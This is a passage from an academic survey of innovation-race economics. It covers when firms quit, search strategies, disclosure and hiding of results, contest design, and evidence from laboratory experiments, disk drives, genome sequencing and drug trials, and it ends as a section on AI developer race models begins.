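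Two beginners both enter the race, and a firm that falls one level behind stays in. A beginner facing an expert quits, although it would win 16% of the time if it continued. If the prize is 7 instead, a beginner quits as soon as its rival becomes an intermediate, and if the prize is 11, it never quits. Fairly small changes in the prize therefore determine whether a "significant" lead, one large enough to make the rival quit, is one level, two levels or larger than any lead possible in the race.

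The leader never quits. The firms differ only in experience, so at any moment the leader expects at least as much from continuing as the follower does. If only one of them can profit, it is the leader, and the follower knows this.

Lippman and McCardle show that the argument can fail when the firms value the invention differently or are not equally efficient at research. The leader may then be the one to drop out. In the example, suppose an intermediate values the discovery at only 3.5 and already has its experience from an earlier project. If it were alone, continuing would be worth 0.17. But if its rival is a beginner that values the discovery at 12, the beginner will stay whatever happens, because the prize is large enough for it to continue even against an expert. Staying would then cost the leader slightly more than it could expect to win, so the leader quits.

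Doraszelski groups Lippman and McCardle's model with the multi-stage races, in which followers tend to fall further behind. Random learning therefore keeps firms competing when the race is close, but gives a distant follower little reason to continue.

### One prize, many places to look

The common-target duel assumes that both firms must do the same work in the same order. But a team looking for a drug among 100 candidate compounds can test them in any order, even though only one works and it is the same one for every team.

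Suppose one of 100 compounds is the right one. The leader has tested 60 and the follower 50, all without success, and neither knows which ones the other has tried. Each tests its remaining compounds in random order at the same speed. The right compound is equally likely to turn up in any of the leader's 40 remaining tests and, independently, in any of the follower's 50. The follower therefore wins 40% of the time, as it does with independent targets. If each knew which compounds the other had ruled out, both would have the same ones left to try, and the follower's chance would be 50%.

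So a shared prize is fatal to a follower of equal speed only when there is a single route to it.

Fershtman and Rubinstein (1997), in *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures*, explain why rivals would search in random order. Two players look for a prize worth 1 in one of N boxes. Each first decides how many search units to pay for, each of which can open one box per period. After seeing each other's choice, they choose what order to open the boxes in. Neither sees which boxes the other has opened.

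With 100 boxes and a cost of 0.09 per search unit, each player buys five units in equilibrium and can open all the boxes in 20 periods. If the players split the boxes between them, they would find the prize in 5.5 periods on average. But if one player's order is predictable, the other can open each box one period earlier and win 95% of the time. Fershtman and Rubinstein prove that, as long as the search could last at least three periods, every box must be equally likely to be opened in each period. The players then often open the same empty boxes, and take 7.2 periods on average to find the prize.

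The two players also overspend. Each pays 0.45 for an even chance at a prize worth 1, so together they spend 90% of its value. A single search unit costing 0.09 would also have found the prize, though much more slowly. A player with fewer units than its rival wins less often than it would in a memoryless race. With half as many units, it wins 25% of the time instead of 33%, because the faster player will have opened every box when the slower one is only halfway through.

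Players who need to be unpredictable may both avoid the most promising box at first. Suppose that, with five units each, one box has a 1.8% chance of containing the prize and each of the others has about 1%. A single searcher would open the likelier box first. With two searchers, there is some chance that neither opens it in the first period, because if one were certain to start there, the other could leave that box until last and get ahead on the rest.

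These results depend on failures being private. Matros and Smirnov instead assume that each player sees where the other has searched. In their model, a prize is equally likely to be anywhere on an island, and in each period both players choose how much of the unsearched area to cover. If both find the prize at the same time, it loses its value, as might happen when two firms make the same discovery and compete on price. Matros and Smirnov give the example of Lockheed and Douglas, which developed similar jets in the 1960s.

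Since both players see everything, neither can be behind, but they may search the same ground in the same period. Suppose the island has 50 units, the prize is 100, searching costs 1 per unit and there is only one period. If the players cannot coordinate, each searches 25 units chosen at random. Each then has a 25% chance of finding the prize alone, so the expected value of 25 just covers the cost. If they could avoid each other's ground, each would still search 25 units but would win 50% of the time, for an expected profit of 25.

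Matros and Smirnov prove that without coordination, competition also uses up the whole value of the prize in the many-period game. If the players coordinate even partially and the island is small enough, they search all of it and both expect a profit. Firms can coordinate without an agreement. For example, a drug company's rivals can guess where it will look next from its clinical trials, existing patents and choice of specialists.

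In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004), two firms each choose between two research projects in every period, after seeing each other's past choices. If the projects differ only in how likely they are to be the right one, the firms divide their work efficiently. If the projects also differ in cost or some other respect, there may be too much duplication or too little. According to Matros and Smirnov, when one project costs more, there is an equilibrium in which the firms work on the expensive one too often.

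A firm may choose a worse project just to avoid its rival, even though society may be better off with two teams on the better one, so duplication is not always the problem. It helps if firms can see each other's choices, but they still may not divide the work sensibly.

### More searchers, less searching

Firms may also stay out and leave the searching to others. The working paper *Treasure game* finds that rivals search small islands too intensively but hold back on large ones in the hope that others will search first. With three or more players, a larger island may take less time to search than a smaller one. Under the uniform belief, firms have a reason to wait, because each failed search by any firm raises the chance of success in the area that remains.

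Too many potential rivals can discourage entry as well. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who each decide once whether to search for an object. Each knows their own search cost but not the others', and one of those who find the object receives the prize. In this model, inviting more people can lower the chance that anyone finds the object.

For example, suppose anyone who searches is sure to find the object, and everyone's cost is between half the prize and the whole of it. One person invited alone will always search, so success is certain. With an unlimited crowd, the model implies that only people with costs close to half the prize are willing to search, and about 1.6 of them do so on average. The number varies by chance, and 20% of the time nobody searches, because each person stays out expecting that somebody else will probably do it.

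People may also search differently from what these models predict. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four hunt for treasure on a board where 5% of the spaces held treasure, in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster paid 320 and the other two paid 80 each, so searching unexplored ground returned 16 on average, while searching next to a known treasure returned at least 27. Players searched more overall when anyone could use a discovery than when the rest of a cluster was reserved for whoever found its first treasure. In theory, reserving the rest should have encouraged players to look for new clusters.

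Lampert and colleagues link this to a tendency to underweight rare events. Most searches of unexplored ground fail, so players may give too little weight to the value of a success. The players also knew less about the game than the theory assumes. If research teams behave the same way, they may give up on distant prizes sooner than they should under the quitting rules above, even when each failure has improved their odds.

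## Disclosing or hiding intermediate results

The searchers in Fershtman and Rubinstein's model often open boxes that their rival has already found empty, because neither knows where the other has looked. In a race with several steps, firms can also hide successes. A firm that discloses a completed step may earn a patent, a prize or scientific credit, and a rival that learns it is behind may give up. But the rival may also be able to use the result, and knowing that the step is possible encourages it to continue. A follower always gets this encouragement in Choi's race, where every success is public, whereas in later models the leader can keep its success secret.

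### Disclose early, hide late

In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2018) study two firms in a two-stage race whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that discloses a first-stage solution collects a reward, but its rival can then use the solution, and both start the second stage together. If the rival has also secretly solved the first stage, the firms share the first-stage reward. A firm that hides its solution can work on the second stage alone. Only first-stage research costs anything, and neither firm can see whether the other has quit.

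The race has one symmetric equilibrium, in which a firm discloses a solution it finds early, hides one it finds later, and quits if it has found nothing by a certain date.

In the paper's numerical example, the first stage is 80% likely to be feasible. With a year as the unit of time, each firm's first-stage discovery hazard is 1 if the stage is feasible, the second-stage hazard is 0.5, and first-stage research costs 0.8 a year. The two rewards are 1 and 0.2. A firm discloses a solution found in the first five weeks, hides one found in the next ten, and quits if it has found none by then.

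The decision depends on how likely the rival is to catch up. Disclosing is worth 1.1, the whole first reward plus, on average, half the second. A firm that hides its solution gets both rewards, worth 1.2, unless the rival solves the first stage in time, which leaves the firms level and each expecting 0.6. Hiding is therefore better if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of catching up. Five weeks into the race, when the rival will work for ten more weeks before quitting, its chance is exactly one in six. After that, hiding is better because the rival has less time left, and disclosure might keep it in the race when it was about to quit.

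Firms hide intermediate results for longer when the final reward is larger. Raising that reward from 0.2 to 0.5 would lengthen the hiding period from 10 weeks to 24, and if it were 2 or more, firms would never disclose.

Secrecy also changes how competition affects the chance of success. When results are public, as in the earlier drug example, that chance doesn't depend on the number of firms. In this example, where results are secret, two firms quit after a combined 31 weeks of fruitless work, while a lone firm would quit after 36. So the chance that anyone solves the first stage is 36% with two firms and 40% with one.

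Once firms start hiding solutions, a silent rival may already have one. This possibility makes a firm's own success worth less, but it also makes the rival's silence weaker evidence that the stage is impossible. When research is expensive, firms quit while they are still fairly optimistic, and the fear of being second matters more. If research cost 0.2 a year instead of 0.8, two firms would be very slightly more likely to succeed than one.

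### Holding a result back to improve it

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each make a breakthrough in private and choose how long to develop it before publishing. Development makes the result more valuable, but whoever publishes second gets nothing. If breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate, a researcher waits to publish until the result's proportional growth in value has slowed to that rate.

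Suppose a result's value is proportional to the time spent developing it, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A researcher with no rival would publish after ten years. If each of two researchers has a breakthrough hazard of 0.4 a year, they publish after two years. If the hazard is 0.9, they publish after one year, and the result is half as valuable.

Bobtcheff and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, whose attention was drawn in 1856 to a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace on the origin of new species. Darwin was torn between completing a full account of natural selection and publishing quickly. When Wallace sent another paper in 1858, Darwin decided to publish a short sketch.

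The two models differ in what a firm gains by waiting. In Song and Zhao's model, a firm's solution never improves, so the only reason to hide it is that the rival may quit. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, nobody quits, and researchers wait because their results get better. They warn that a rise in the number of patents may therefore reflect a more intense race for priority instead of more productive research.

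### Patenting a better method

In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that discloses its solution gives it away. A firm with a patent can charge for the solution, but it may still prefer secrecy.

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) consider two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Vaccine makers had a similar choice between established viral-vector methods and mRNA. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or use it in secret.

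Suppose developing the product with the old technology takes six years on average. Finding the new technology takes three years, and developing the product with it takes one more. The prize is 60, each firm pays 1 a year, and there is no discounting. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas when one firm has found the new technology and the other has not.

| Choice | Value to the firm with the technology | Value to its rival | Average time until the product |
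|---|---|---|---|
| Patent and license | 51.3 | 7.7 | 6 months |
| Hide | 51.6 | 6.6 | 10.5 months |

Licensing raises the two firms' combined payoff by 0.75, because they finish sooner and spend less. But the rival learns from the patent that it is behind. If it refused a licence, it would stop looking for the new technology and try to finish quickly with the old one. That option is worth 7.7 to it, so the licence fee has to leave it at least that much. A rival that doesn't know it is behind keeps looking for something the other firm already has, and its position is worth only 6.6. Patenting therefore gives the rival 1.1, which is more than the whole gain from licensing.

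With these numbers, firms patent the technology if the prize is below 41 and hide it if the prize is above 41. As the prize grows, the saving from a licence stays the same, but the rival benefits more from being warned. Kim and Poggi conclude that a bigger prize can slow innovation. In the example, a firm gains less than 1% by hiding the technology, but the product takes 75% longer.

These figures assume that a firm can always keep using a technology it discovered itself, even if its rival patents it later. Lawyers call this a prior-use defence. If the defence fails at least one time in five, the firms patent the technology no matter how large the prize is, because keeping it secret is then too risky.

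### Hidden dead ends

A firm can also benefit from hiding its failures. Akcigit and Liu estimate the losses from this secrecy in a race between a stronger and a weaker firm. Both start on a risky line of research that leads either to a valuable drug or to a dead end. A firm that reaches the dead end switches to a safer, less valuable line without telling its rival, which may then spend months repeating the failure.

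The rival's silence can also mislead a firm that has found nothing. A good result would be public, so a long silence suggests that the rival has hit a dead end, especially if the rival works fast. In the paper's drug example, the stronger firm gets a result, good or bad, at a rate of 6.5% a month and the weaker firm at 2.6%. Both start out thinking there is a 17% chance that the risky line is good. After three years without news, the stronger firm puts that chance at 9% and the weaker firm at 6%. The weaker firm then switches to the safe line, and may be abandoning a good project that its rival hasn't finished.

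Akcigit and Liu use industry figures to estimate that firms that hide dead ends spend an average of 14.9 years of research on risky lines for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they share their dead ends. The estimated cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. Akcigit and Liu describe these estimates as a simple exercise.

In their model, secrecy destroys 12% of the project's value even if the safe line offers a profit of only $1. A firm that finds a dead end stays silent because reporting it would bring its rival onto the safe line and threaten that profit. If the profit were zero, the firm would have no reason to hide anything.

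The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a firm with so little to protect would report a dead end for a small payment. Akcigit and Liu calculate that paying the weaker firm 50 cents and the stronger one 20 cents for reporting a dead end would remove the whole loss. A professional custom of publishing failures might have the same effect. If the safe line's profit were $10 million, the payments would have to be $4.7 million and $1.8 million, to save $22 million. An outside body would have to hold the money, since a firm that has already heard about a dead end has no reason to pay for the news. Firms would also have to prove that their dead ends were real.

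### Staying because a rival stays

In Moscarini and Squintani's race, each firm starts with its own private estimate of how promising the project is. During the race it sees only whether its rival is still competing, and a firm that quits can't return. A rival's staying is encouraging, because a firm with a poor estimate would already have left.

Suppose each firm has run a private pilot experiment, and a quicker success in the pilot suggests a higher discovery hazard in the race. Before the pilots, both firms thought the hazard was exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 a year. Each firm needs an expected hazard of at least 0.5 a year to cover its costs. Firm A's pilot succeeded after one year. The paper's formulas imply that A will stay in the race for 1.8 years if firm B does.

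If B quits after 1.2 years, A can work out that B's pilot took almost 1.9 years, which is worse than A had assumed. A's estimate of the hazard immediately drops from 0.59 to 0.48, so A quits too and wishes it had left earlier. If the firms had compared pilots at the start, both would have quit after 1.1 years. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse". In the "quitter's curse", a firm with a discouraging estimate leaves too soon because it doesn't know that its rival's estimate was good.

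If firms' estimates were public, firms that differed in costs or ability would almost always quit at different times. Moscarini and Squintani therefore suggest that when quite different firms quit together, they probably had private information. They mention the "fifth-generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme began in the 1980s, all of which ended around the early 1990s. But by then the machines had also publicly failed in the market. Shared bad news can also cause a joint exit, so a joint exit points to private information only where no such news has appeared.

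### When better information is a handicap

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, find that the better-informed firm may be less likely to win. In their model, an established firm and a startup each get a private signal, good or bad, about whether an innovation is feasible, and the established firm's signal is more accurate. The firms are otherwise identical, and each sees when the other quits.

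Suppose the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible, the established firm's signal is right 80% of the time, and the startup's is right 70% of the time. Research is worth its cost as long as the chance of feasibility is above 25%.

If the established firm gets a bad signal, it puts the chance at 20% and stays out. The startup sees this and, if its own signal was good, goes ahead alone, because the two signals together imply a 37% chance. The established firm would also have wanted to compete if it had known about the startup's signal, but finding out would have taken too much unprofitable research. If the established firm's signal is good, it enters, and the startup follows even if its own signal was bad, so they have equal chances of winning.

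Overall, the startup wins 21% of the time and the established firm 18%. Without a rival, the established firm would succeed 37% of the time and the startup 33%.

The startup does better because it can learn cheaply from a well-informed rival. If firms can't see each other quit, the better-informed firm has the higher expected profit. The startup's advantage also disappears if its own signal is worthless or the established firm's is perfect. Even in the original race, each firm gains from improving its own information, so a worse signal would not help the established firm.

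Awaya and Krishna prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome when the gap in information is large, but the effect may be modest in practice. They cite Igami (2017), a study of hard-disk makers that attributes about 60% of the turnover among firms to a different cause: established firms gain less from a new product because it replaces one they already sell.

### What a contest organizer should announce

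In Song and Zhao's model, a firm hides a late success because it wants its rival to quit. The organizer of a prize contest usually wants contestants to continue, so it has reason to do the reverse, staying silent early and announcing progress just before they would give up.

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) analyses disclosure in a contest with two contestants and two stages. The first stage may be impossible, and only the organizer and the successful contestant know when someone has completed it. The organizer could show progress on a live leaderboard, say nothing until somebody finishes, or stay silent for a fixed period and then report.

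Suppose the first stage has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if it is, each contestant has a discovery hazard of 1 a year. The second stage has a hazard of 0.1 a year. After a year without progress, a contestant who sees an empty leaderboard puts the chance of feasibility at 12%. Without a leaderboard, the contestant would put it at 26%, but would also think there is a 62% chance of already being behind if the stage is feasible.

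If expected spending on prizes is the same and the final prize is large enough to keep a follower in the contest, someone is more likely to finish when intermediate results are hidden than when a leaderboard shows them. But successful contests take less time on average with a leaderboard, because news of the first success keeps the other contestant working. When results are hidden, a contestant may quit without knowing that a rival has shown the first stage to be possible.

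A silent period combines these advantages. Bimpikis and colleagues end it when contestants with no progress would otherwise quit. If somebody has completed the first stage by then, the organizer announces it and both contestants continue; otherwise both leave. They prove that this policy is better for the organizer than a leaderboard. It is also better than a single grand prize with no announcements if the second stage is very slow and the first is sufficiently unlikely to be feasible.

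The follower will stay only if the final prize is large enough. If effort costs 1 a year and the discount rate is 5%, a leader in the example will finish for a prize of 10, but a follower needs 12.5. An intermediate award can also give contestants a reason to report progress they might prefer to hide. The organizer can then tell everyone else about that progress by announcing the award. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations and set a progress prize for a 1% improvement.

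Halac and colleagues study single-step contests in which the organizer needs only one success. They prove that if successes are public, it is best to give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. If successes stay hidden until the end, equal sharing is best. As in the earlier drug example, the hidden contest can be better than the public one.

Their two-period model shows why an organizer may have to make both changes at once. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, each of two contestants has a 70% chance of success in any period they work. The prize is 100, and working for a period costs 7. The table gives the expected return from working in the second period for a contestant who worked and failed in the first. In the public contests, the rival has also failed.

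| Contest | Expected return from second-period work |
|---|---|
| Public, first to succeed wins | 3.8 |
| Public, equal shares | 3.8 |
| Hidden, first to succeed wins | 3.2 |
| Hidden, equal shares | 8.8 |

Only the last contest covers the cost of 7. Contestants who know that both have failed think the project is probably impossible. Hiding the results keeps them more hopeful but, as in the drug example, encourages work only if they share the prize. The chance of at least one success is 49.6% in the last contest and 45.5% in the public winner-takes-all contest.

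Because some of the extra work is duplication, hidden sharing suits an organizer who cares much more about getting the innovation than about contestants' costs. If everyone already knows that the innovation is feasible, hiding results has no benefit, and the public winner-takes-all contest is best.

Halac and colleagues show that, for a broad class of contests, the best policy is to share the prize equally and stay silent until a set number of contestants have succeeded. More contestants can then raise the chance of an innovation.

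## Evidence from laboratories and industries

The models differ on whether the leader or the follower works harder, and on how a rival's failure affects effort. In a laboratory, researchers can set the prize, the costs and the distance to the finish, and watch what people do. The stakes are higher in real industries, but outsiders can rarely see how much firms spend or how close they are to a discovery.

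### A patent race in the laboratory

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play ten two-player races each, with a new opponent every time. Each round, both players chose to advance zero, one or two points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both advanced, each got a bonus point, which represents learning from a rival's research. The first to reach 16 points won 20, and players who tied split the prize. Players could see each other's points and past choices.

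Some races started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead. The follower needed 16 more points to finish in the long races and 8 in the short ones.

The game is a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race with delayed observation. Level players should both sprint, and a follower two or more points behind should quit, which lets the leader go slowly. A two-point lead should therefore be very valuable. In a long race that starts level, both players should sprint for six rounds, pay 4.8 each and split the prize, for a profit of 5.2 each. A player who starts two points ahead should win alone at the slow pace, for a profit of 17.2.

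The table shows how hard people actually worked, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Position at the start of a round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The multi-stage race and the tug-of-war both predict this order, and players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In Doraszelski's model, the follower often works harder because the leader's past work gives it a chance of winning even if it stops. The result doesn't count against that model, because a leader's points in this game bring it closer to the finish but give it no chance of winning if it stops work.

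Followers gave up much less readily than the theory predicts. When they were two points behind, they quit only 21% of the time and sprinted 61% of the time. They quit 53% of the time when four points behind, and nearly always when five or more behind. Leaders also worked harder than they needed to, sprinting 73% of the time when they were two points ahead. So a lead discourages followers gradually, and there is no sign that a tiny lead ends the race at once.

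In long races that started with a two-point gap, this extra competition wasted 20% of the profit the players could have made together, where the theory predicts no waste. In long races that started level, players wasted 27%, less than the predicted 38%. Kassab and Xie suggest that one player often fell behind in these races, which reduced the competition.

Effort in this game should depend on the gap between the players, not on the distance to the finish. Average effort was higher in the short races (1.34) than in the long ones (1.19), but almost all of the difference came from sessions that began with the short races. By the time those players reached the long races, they had learned to ease off when they were behind. In sessions that began with the long races, average effort was 1.35 in the long races and 1.38 in the short ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people speed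 up because the prize is near.

Kassab and Xie also find that players invested more after rounds in which they received the bonus point. They interpret this as encouragement from the rival's research. But players received the bonus only when both players had invested, so the result may just mean that active players tended to stay active.

Earlier experiments, as Kassab and Xie describe them, gave mixed results. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, where progress depends partly on luck, and found that leaders did not invest more than followers. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stiffer product-market competition led firms that were level to invest more and laggards to invest less, which fits the multi-stage pattern better. Silipo (2005) let players choose to do research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but they stopped as they neared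 the finish.

### A laboratory race with a safety choice

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied shortcuts instead of spending. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary technology company competing against one other. In every round, a safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race could first end after the fifth round, with a 20% chance of ending then and after each later round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100.

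Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. At the end, however, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a winner who had always been unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

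These rules reward a player for being slightly less safe than its rival. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins by half a step and can expect 99, because its chance of a setback is only 10%. But if both are unsafe in every round, each can expect 7. In the 10% group, two players who are always unsafe can expect 61 each, so unsafe play doesn't lower their expected payoff overall.

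After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and that a separate measure of each person's taste for risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis done afterwards. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would act unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

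The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had made safe choices in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised its odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. If the player had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate is reversed, with unsafe choices more likely for a player further ahead. The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from imitation, because a player who chooses safe development loses ground only when its rival makes an unsafe choice.

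The behaviour resembles that of Liu's follower, who turns to a risky method to catch up, but the incentives differ. Liu's risky method can set a firm back, whereas in this experiment unsafe choices always speed up progress and only a winner can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose can therefore be unsafe without expecting a penalty. This would not be true of a company that accidents would hurt whether it was ahead or behind.

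### What volunteers can show about companies

An experiment like this can show that certain incentives are enough to make ordinary people take risks, even with no investors to satisfy and no history with their rival. It can't show how often companies would do the same. The prize of 100 was worth £2, and players had two minutes for each decision. Companies, unlike the players, have regulators, reputations and staff who may object. Fernández Domingos and Han also point out that the risk in their game was private, whereas real safety failures can harm other people.

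The design also limits the conclusions in other ways. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. The three groups took part at different times and differed in background. In the 10% group, 69% of the players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The race also had no finish line, because it ended on a date unrelated to anyone's progress. It is closer to Reinganum's race with a deadline, except that the players didn't know the date.

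### Disk drives

In at least one real industry, firms behind the technological leader seem to have innovated more than the leader did. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found this pattern among makers of computer disk drives. The incentive to race was strong because, according to *Is AI like disk drives*, the firm with the highest storage density could take significant market share from its competitors.

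Lerner's result agrees with a separate model that Reinganum published in 1983, in which an established firm gains less from a new product because it would lose sales of its old one. Lerner's pattern was weaker for firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods with many new entrants. Strategic rivalry probably matters less in those cases, so the difference supports the idea that firms were responding to one another.

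Lerner's finding also fits Doraszelski's model, in which a leader eases off because its knowledge already gives it a good chance of success, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right. A firm that has just released a record-breaking drive may also simply be between product generations.

In Kassab and Xie's experiment, by contrast, a follower had to make up all the lost ground before it could win, and a leader had no existing sales to protect. Each generation of disk drives was more like a new race. In *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure*, Lee (2010) found that when leading disk-drive makers disclosed what they knew, laggards tended to imitate it, while the leaders reached the next product generation sooner. This suggests that a leader can sometimes reveal its results and stay ahead, because followers spend time copying them. In Song and Zhao's model, disclosure instead lets the rival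 start the next stage level with the leader.

### The Human Genome Project

The race to sequence the human genome shows a leader responding to a challenger. The public project had been running for eight years when Celera entered. The project then moved its target date two years earlier, to 2003, and met it. Doraszelski's claim that Celera won is disputable, because the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

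Lee and Wilde's model would predict the earlier deadline, since a new rival makes losing the race by waiting more likely. The deadline also fits the multi-stage race, in which a leader speeds up when a follower draws level. But a target date doesn't measure effort, and sequencing machines were improving quickly, so the project might have moved the date anyway. The public project also released its data as it worked, which helped Celera catch up in a way that most of the models don't allow.

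Both teams also knew roughly how far they had to go, so the case is evidence about a race over a known distance.

### Learning from rivals' failed drugs

Drug development offers better evidence on races in which firms don't know whether they can succeed. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger measured how often firms dropped a project in the six months after a rival abandoned a related one.

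| Rival's abandoned project | Change in the chance that a firm drops its own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Firms dropped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so the largest effect would raise a typical project's quarterly chance of being dropped to about 2.5%. Krieger estimates that without this learning, firms would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials. The money they saved or moved elsewhere came to more than $2 billion.

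A rival's failure improves a firm's sales prospects but may also be evidence that the firm's own drug won't work. The discouraging effect was stronger when the drugs worked in the same way, as the models of learning from failure predict. The smaller effect across diseases suggests that firms' prospects are partly shared, so real projects fall between common and independent targets. When the drugs worked differently and few other rivals were developing treatments for the disease, a failure made the remaining firms more likely to continue.

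In Krieger's data, firms were no more likely than usual to drop their projects in the months before a rival's announcement. This makes it less likely that the main explanation is similar drugs failing at about the same time, without either firm learning from the other. Firms with projects in phase III, where they already have better evidence of their own, did not respond to phase II failures.

The firms Krieger studied learned from announcements, whereas in most of the models a firm grows pessimistic because time passes without a success. The study shows when firms quit but not whether they slowed down first, so it can't test the prediction that effort declines gradually.

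### When firms have to publish their failures

A US rule that took effect in 2017 required companies to publish the results of more drug trials, including trials of drugs that never reached the market. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) compared phase II trials before and after the rule.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials reported within two years | 85% | 92% |
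| Unsuccessful trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |

The gap between successes and failures before the rule supports Akcigit and Liu's argument that firms keep their dead ends secret. But forcing firms to reveal them may have slowed research. Cunningham and colleagues found that firms not only ran longer trials but also took longer to move from phase I to phase II. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

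The paper's model shows why a firm might wait for a rival's results. Suppose a trial costs 2, has a 30% chance of success and pays 10 if it succeeds. Waiting one period reduces the value of any profit by 10%, and the two firms' drugs don't compete for customers. Starting now is worth 1 on average. If the rival starts first, suppose there is a 50% chance that the two drugs are bound to have the same outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. Waiting is then worth 1.2 on average if the rival is sure to publish, because the firm can skip its own trial if the rival's fails. If the rival has less than about a one-in-three chance of publishing, the firm should start now.

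A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs. The timing of new trials provides more direct evidence. After 2017, but not before, firms were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as firms waiting to learn. It also resembles the pause in Klein and colleagues' model, where investors hold back until the first results are due.

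An earlier US disclosure rule may have had a similar effect. NEOMA Business School, summarizing research by Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that some companies scaled back their trials. If they had kept up with their peers, affected patients would have gained an estimated 7.6 million years of healthy life. Sharing dead ends reduces duplicated work, as Akcigit and Liu calculated, but these studies suggest that the delay could offset some of that benefit.

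### Visible rankings in prediction contests

Online prediction contests let researchers study what happens when competitors can watch each other's progress. On the website Kaggle, contestants can submit predictions several times before a deadline, and a public leaderboard ranks their scores. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2018) fits a model of competition to 55 of these contests and uses it to estimate what would happen if the organizers hid the leaderboard, divided the prize differently or restricted entry. Hiding the leaderboard had the largest estimated effect.

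This supports the disclosure models' claim that information can matter as much as prizes. Those models don't give a single answer on whether rankings help because, as Lemus and Marshall explain, a low rank may persuade some contestants to quit and others to keep working. In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, the best policy is often to stay silent at first and announce progress later, rather than show a leaderboard from the first day. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for an organizer who wants as much effort as possible.

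Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, tested another way to keep people working by making prizes depend on events during the contest as well as on the final ranking. Both their model and a randomized trial showed significantly better results with these prizes. This fits Konrad and Kovenock's finding that followers keep competing when each step has its own prize. But in a Kaggle contest the best score at a fixed date wins, so it can't show how people behave when the first to reach a finish line wins.

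### Racing towards an unknown distance

None of these studies tests how competitors behave when nobody knows how far away the finish line is. Kassab and Xie's players could count the points they still needed. Drug companies know which trials they have to pass and are mainly uncertain about whether the drug works. The closest experiment may be one by Sbriglia and Hey (1994), in which competing players paid to try letters in search of a hidden combination. Kassab and Xie consider tasks like this too complex to give clear theoretical predictions.

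It therefore remains untested whether competitors work harder after repeated failure when they know the finish line lies within some limit, and ease off when it could be very far away. These studies also do not show whether a follower gives up sooner when it knows it shares a target with the leader, or whether spending drops when competitors pass a point where they had hoped to find the prize.

The laboratory results give conflicting hints about how people would differ from the models. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, followers kept going when they should have quit, which suggests people might continue too long in a search that looks less and less promising. In Lampert and colleagues' experiment, treasure hunters seemed to give too little weight to rare successes, which would make people quit too early.

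The disagreement between Doraszelski's model and the multi-stage race is also unresolved. An experiment could test it by keeping the prize and costs the same and changing only whether past research can produce a discovery after work stops. According to the models, that change alone could determine whether the leader or the follower works harder.

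## AI race models and what developers know about each other

In most of the models so far, a competitor has to spend more to go faster. In AI race models, it can also go faster by giving up safety, as players could in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, but this risks causing a disaster. This trade-off changes the value of information, because competitors may take fewer risks when they don't know how they compare with one another.

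### Why knowing more can be dangerous

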